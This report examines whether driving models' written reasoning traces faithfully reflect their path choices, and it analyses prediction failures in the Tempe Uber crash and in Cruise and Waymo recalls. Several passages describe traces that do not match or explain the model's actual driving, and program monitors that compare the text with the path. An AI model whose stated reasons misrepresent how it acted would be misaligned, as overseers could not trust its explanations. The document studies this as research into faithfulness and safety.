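| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The false text overrode the cameras for a pedestrian but not for a car. A model whose reasons affect its driving can therefore crash because of a mistake in its own text, while ORION is largely protected because it ignores what its text means. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting the text's influence on safety-critical actions. For example, a company could let the text slow the car but not cancel braking for a detected obstacle. This would make the car safer, but its text would no longer fully explain its driving.

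It is harder to establish how often a model follows an instruction. Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved but not whether the change matched the new text. Alpamayo-R1 accepts user commands and route information. The route information improves its accuracy, but NVIDIA does not report how often the model follows commands. Cartender's results show that the rate can be low even for feasible instructions.

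Chembu and colleagues ran a similar test on ten driving models. They described a change to the scene in words, for instance that a green light had turned red, and asked each model for a new path. Nobody can record what a driver would have done in the changed scene, so an AI-based process produced the reference paths. Over three seconds, Alpamayo-1.5's paths were on average 2.70 metres from the reference paths, compared with 1.31 metres from the real path when nothing had changed. Some of the models kept to nearly the same path, some swerved wildly and some stopped.

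### Written reasons in forecasts of other road users

The argument from agreement is even weaker for CoT-Drive, whose neural network forecasts other road users' movements from their recorded tracks and a written description of the scene. The text can be wrong about why a road user moves and about why the network forecast that movement. Suppose it says that the cyclist will swing out because of the van, and the cyclist does. A recording can confirm the movement, but it can't confirm that the cyclist was avoiding the van rather than a pothole, or that the forecast depended on the van rather than on the cyclist's track alone.

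Liao and colleagues got better forecasts with better descriptions, but given ORION's response to shuffled words, we can't assume that the descriptions' meaning caused the improvement. An easy test would be to give CoT-Drive shuffled descriptions and descriptions with one fact reversed.

### Why developers want traces anyway

Foutter and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that faithfully reflects how the model chose its path. A developer can want the first without the second, because learning to write reasons may keep a car on the road more often, as NVIDIA's simulations suggest, even if the finished model barely uses the text. Developers can also reward the written reasons, as well as the path, during reinforcement learning.

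NVIDIA argues that using a single model for paths, scene understanding and labelling helps with debugging, because separate models make it hard to compare outputs and investigate behaviour. A trace that names the wrong colour for a traffic light reveals a fault in the part of the model that writes text, but doesn't show that this fault caused a bad path. An engineer should replace the colour in the text and rerun the model to see whether the path changes before trying to repair anything.

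A program could compare the text with the path and, when they disagree, slow the car or save the scene for engineers. It could catch cases like one of Foutter and colleagues' edited scenes, in which a planner generated text about needing to slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up. The program would work without information about which output caused the other, but it would miss every case in which both are wrong in the same way. With Alpamayo-1.5, it would also raise many false alarms unless it allowed for text that lags behind the car's braking.

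NVIDIA also doesn't necessarily expect these models to drive customers' cars. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* describes them as teachers from which companies train smaller models. An occasional false reason would do little harm if a company used the traces to search millions of clips for cyclists passing parked vans. But if the smaller model learns only the paths, the teacher's text explains a model that isn't in the car. If it also learns to write reasons, the company has to repeat the replacement tests on it, because even Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, which share a design, respond quite differently to the same edits.

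## Prediction failures on public roads: Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix

A researcher who doubts a model's stated reason can change the text and run the model again, but crash investigators have to start with what the car recorded, and outsiders with what the company publishes. Official documents say that the cars wrongly predicted another road user's movement before collisions in Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix, but some of the documents explain much more than others.

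### The forecasts in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own experimental driving software, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

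Uber's software was a modular stack. Perception combined lidar, radar and camera data to detect each object and classify it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The predictor then generated possible paths from the object's goal and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had detected it. The goal depended on the class. For example, an object classed as a vehicle usually got the goal of following its lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the predictor treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the predictor stopped using the object's earlier tracking history.

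The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and first detected the woman from about 107 metres away. Each row below applies until the next one.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
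| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The system changed its classification of her at least seven times and never classified her as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, no forecast put her in the car's path. The forecast at that point treated her as stationary, so the car planned to pass to her right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far for that plan to work. The last forecast wrongly had her travelling along the car's lane instead of across it.

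### Lost history and a missing goal

A single position doesn't show which way a person is moving. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, someone covers about 4 metres in three seconds, more than the width of a lane. Together, the recorded positions should have made the crossing fairly obvious, but the predictor kept discarding them.

Lost history was probably only part of the problem. The system classified the pedestrian as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for her to walk about 1.5 metres. For nearly all of that time, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal it assigned to her as a bicycle seems to have outweighed the sideways movement it had recorded.

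Classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough either, because crossing away from a crosswalk was not among the pedestrian goals in Uber's software. The software could forecast such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while the classification stayed the same. Like IGP2 and GRIT, it relied largely on a list of goals, and Uber had good reason to include this kind of crossing. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators were trained for people crossing away from crosswalks and told investigators that they encountered them.

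### One second without braking

The software classed the situation as an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

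After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe it sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour for a right turn at the next junction. Someone looking only at its speed might have thought it was responding to her.

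Even if braking had started without the delay, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at 30 to 35 mph. Braking could build up at only 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching the full 7 metres per second squared would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time that remained. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed the system to brake even when braking could only soften an impact, and raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit, the same calculation gives an impact at a little over 20 mph. A correct forecast made earlier would have prevented the collision.

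The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. In the CW-Net tests, a similar rule-based backup stopped the car when its planner would have driven it into a cyclist.

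Much of the fault in Tempe lay in how these parts were combined. A classifier will sometimes change its label for a person pushing a bicycle at night. Discarding the history makes sense if a new label means that the earlier detections belonged to something else. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system that still produces false alarms. In Tempe, however, the changing labels erased the record of the pedestrian's movement, which delayed the warning, and the braking rules then used up most of the time left. Testing the predictor with correct, stable labels would not have exposed this problem.

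### What the logs settled

The Volvo's factory-fitted recorders stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, mainly about the car's own movement. The classes and forecasts came from Uber, which gave investigators a large dataset and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical group included the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and an adviser from Volvo. The reconstruction therefore depended on Uber's cooperation as well as its records.

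Investigators could locate the failure fairly precisely from the records. The software had reported no sensor faults, perception had detected the woman in time, and the forecasts had been wrong in specific ways. The logs also contradicted the operator's statement that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet had recorded no input from her, and a video service's records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

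It is less clear why the classifier kept changing its classification of her. One passage of the report attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to her position away from a crosswalk. A later passage says the software could identify pedestrians and attributes the failure to the difficulty of identifying objects. The log records the classes but not the reasons for them, so the classifier itself remained a black box to investigators.

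Uber tested its repairs by simulating the crash with software from September 2018. This software kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and it included crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. In the simulation, it identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, forecast her path correctly and started braking in time to prevent the crash.

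This result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes. The new software also classified the pedestrian correctly, so the result doesn't show how much the changes to the predictor contributed. A more useful test would have given the new predictor the old software's changing classifications.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight. These conclusions fit with the technical findings, because Uber expected an experimental predictor to make mistakes and relied on a person to catch them.

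### San Francisco: a bus with a hidden front

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The Robot Report gives the speed as about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint.

Cruise described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The car at first perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. Then the rear section completely hid the front, and the bus began to slow down. Cruise's software wrongly determined that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

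This is almost the reverse of the mistake in Tempe, where Uber's predictor discarded past observations that were still useful. Cruise's software kept relying on an assumption about the front section after the visible rear had begun to contradict it. A rule that always keeps the history, or always favours the latest measurement, would fix one of these failures but risk causing the other.

The recall covered 300 vehicles. Cruise traced the fault to a software release from 12 January and installed an update across its fleet on 25 March, two days after the collision. In the filing, Cruise states that it "has determined" the problem would not recur, but does not describe how it tested this. Cruise's full account, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), does not describe a test either.

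A convincing test would run the new software on the recorded approach to the bus, then on many variations in which the front of the bus disappears from view at different moments and the bus brakes more or less sharply. It would also check that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily behind articulated buses.

The filing explains the situation that triggered the fault, information that most hidden states don't reveal. But it doesn't say whether the link between the two sections was hand-written or learned by a network, or what the January release had changed. It also gives no probabilities. If the predictor gave a 20% chance that the bus would stop, the planner may have been at fault for not allowing for it, whereas a 0.1% chance would make the predictor the more likely cause.

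### Phoenix: one pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards along the central turning lane. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, neither Waymo car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

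According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. In this situation, the software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion" of the towed vehicle. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) is a little more definite and attributes the error to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

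Neither document includes the forecast itself. Vehicles usually travel in the direction they face, and towed vehicles usually follow the one in front. A predictor that had learned the first regularity might have forecast that the pickup would drive off the way it was facing, while one that had learned the second might have forecast that it would swing in behind the tow truck and clear the lane. These errors would need different repairs, and the filing doesn't show which, if either, occurred.

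The second collision shows that the first wasn't a chance event. Two human drivers might misjudge the pickup for different reasons, and one might well avoid it, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. An average over millions of miles can make such a fault look negligible until several cars encounter the situation at once.

Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles and updated them between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. It says it rigorously tested and validated the repair, but it does not describe the tests or give results.

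### A prediction change that led cars past school buses

At least one later Waymo recall also involved prediction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's software had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

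Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to the filing, the repair stops the car from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for a school bus. The filing doesn't mention any correction to the predictions, so the software may still wrongly determine that the car is in the way. The change limits the effect of that error without correcting it. This may be the safer choice, since a rule about school buses should hold whatever the predictor outputs.

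The case also shows why a better average score isn't enough to approve a new predictor. The August release may well have improved most forecasts, but it also changed the input to an older feature elsewhere in the software. Testing the new predictor alone could easily have missed that change.

| Recall | Vehicles | From first known incident to first update | What the company says about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
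| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 2 days | It "has determined" the fault would not recur |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 9 days | It tested and validated the repair |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | 44 days | Validation was successful |

Waymo's recalls in 2026 have mostly concerned faults other than prediction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, the company says its cars might slow down for floodwater on faster roads but not stop. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871, it says cars entered motorway construction zones because of wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, which leaves open whether perception or planning was at fault.

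The construction-zone recall is a reason not to take a company's word that a repair works. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and resumed motorway driving on 25 June. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, its cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, and that three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later.

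California then barred Waymo from its motorways. Days later, the company filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One covers closed lanes, and the other covers cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. The interim remedy for closed lanes is to keep the cars off motorways, which prevents the fault there even if no one understands its cause.

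### Tesla and the end-to-end case

Tesla's supervised driving software, sold as Full Self-Driving, offers a contrast because the company has moved it from a modular design towards an end-to-end network. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine how well the software detects and responds to poor visibility, and to review any updates that might affect this, along with Tesla's assessment of their safety.

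A second investigation, opened in October 2025 and covering about 2.9 million cars, concerns red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. It also examines whether drivers had any warning of what the car was about to do and enough time to respond. The cars' behaviour prompted both investigations, and the opening documents don't attribute it to a particular part of the software.

A table like the one from Tempe would be harder to interpret if the car used an end-to-end driving network. The company could log any boxes and forecasts that the network displays, but, as in PARA-Drive, the plan might not depend on them. Investigators would therefore need access to the software at least as much as to the logs. With the exact software version and the camera recordings, they could remove the pedestrian or improve the visibility and rerun the network.

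### What companies have to record

At the time of the Tempe crash, federal guidance listed data recording among 12 safety topics for automated vehicles, but companies didn't have to follow it. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

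An engineer would want to know whether the predictor had allowed for someone appearing from behind the SUV. The crash report covers details such as the location, the injuries and a description of events, but it doesn't have to include the car's forecasts. NHTSA opened an investigation and can request more information, but it can obtain only forecasts that the company has kept or can recreate.

The recall form has a field for the cause, but that field is empty or contains "NR" ("not reported") in all five of the Cruise and Waymo filings described here. Some filings include a partial explanation in the description of the defect instead.

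UN rules have required recorders for some automated driving since Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping. The recorder stores events such as switching the system on, a request for the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they don't include forecasts of what other road users will do. The broader UN regulation adopted in 2026 also requires monitoring, but a company could probably do much of that by counting collisions, near misses and traffic violations, without keeping the system's internal predictions.

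Storage space is unlikely to be the obstacle. Suppose a car stores six paths for each of 30 road users, with a position for every tenth of a second over the next 8 seconds. With two four-byte coordinates per position, one set of forecasts takes about 115 kilobytes. Ten sets per second for the 30 seconds before a crash would take about 35 megabytes, less than many short videos. Camera and lidar recordings need far more space, but companies would have to keep those too to rerun the software.

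### Finding a cause, preventing a fault and stepping in

In Tempe, the readable classes and forecasts were very useful for finding a cause, but the NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the woman's death. Being able to see what went wrong, which people often cite as the reason readable systems are safer, can prevent another crash only if someone makes the right repair and tests it properly.

Companies can also prevent harm from a fault without fully explaining it. Volvo's emergency braking might have saved the woman even if nobody learned why the classifier kept changing its label for her. And explaining a fault doesn't guarantee a lasting repair, as suggested by the Waymo cars that entered closed motorway lanes again.

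An operator has much less time to intervene. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped before reaching the woman by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site, or about 2 seconds before impact. The first forecast that put her in the car's path came half a second after that deadline. Until then, a screen showing the forecasts would have shown the object as stationary or staying in the next lane. The display would have accurately represented the software's forecasts, and it could have reassured an operator who should have been braking.

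The repeated changes in the object's classification might have been a better warning than the forecasts. The perception system had changed the classification twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, and it made several more changes over the next second and a half. A simple rule could automatically slow the car when an object near its path keeps changing class. Engineers could test such a rule on recorded drives to measure how often it would slow the car unnecessarily.

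The cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had no driver to take over. A remote operator would have had little chance of reacting to the braking bus. In Phoenix, however, several minutes passed between the two collisions, which could be long enough to keep other cars away from the tow truck if somebody learned of the first contact and understood it quickly. It isn't clear from the filing when Waymo's staff found out. Waymo has since made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a motorway construction zone. Such help can work when a car is stuck in the wrong place for a minute, but not when a forecast goes wrong 1.2 seconds before impact.
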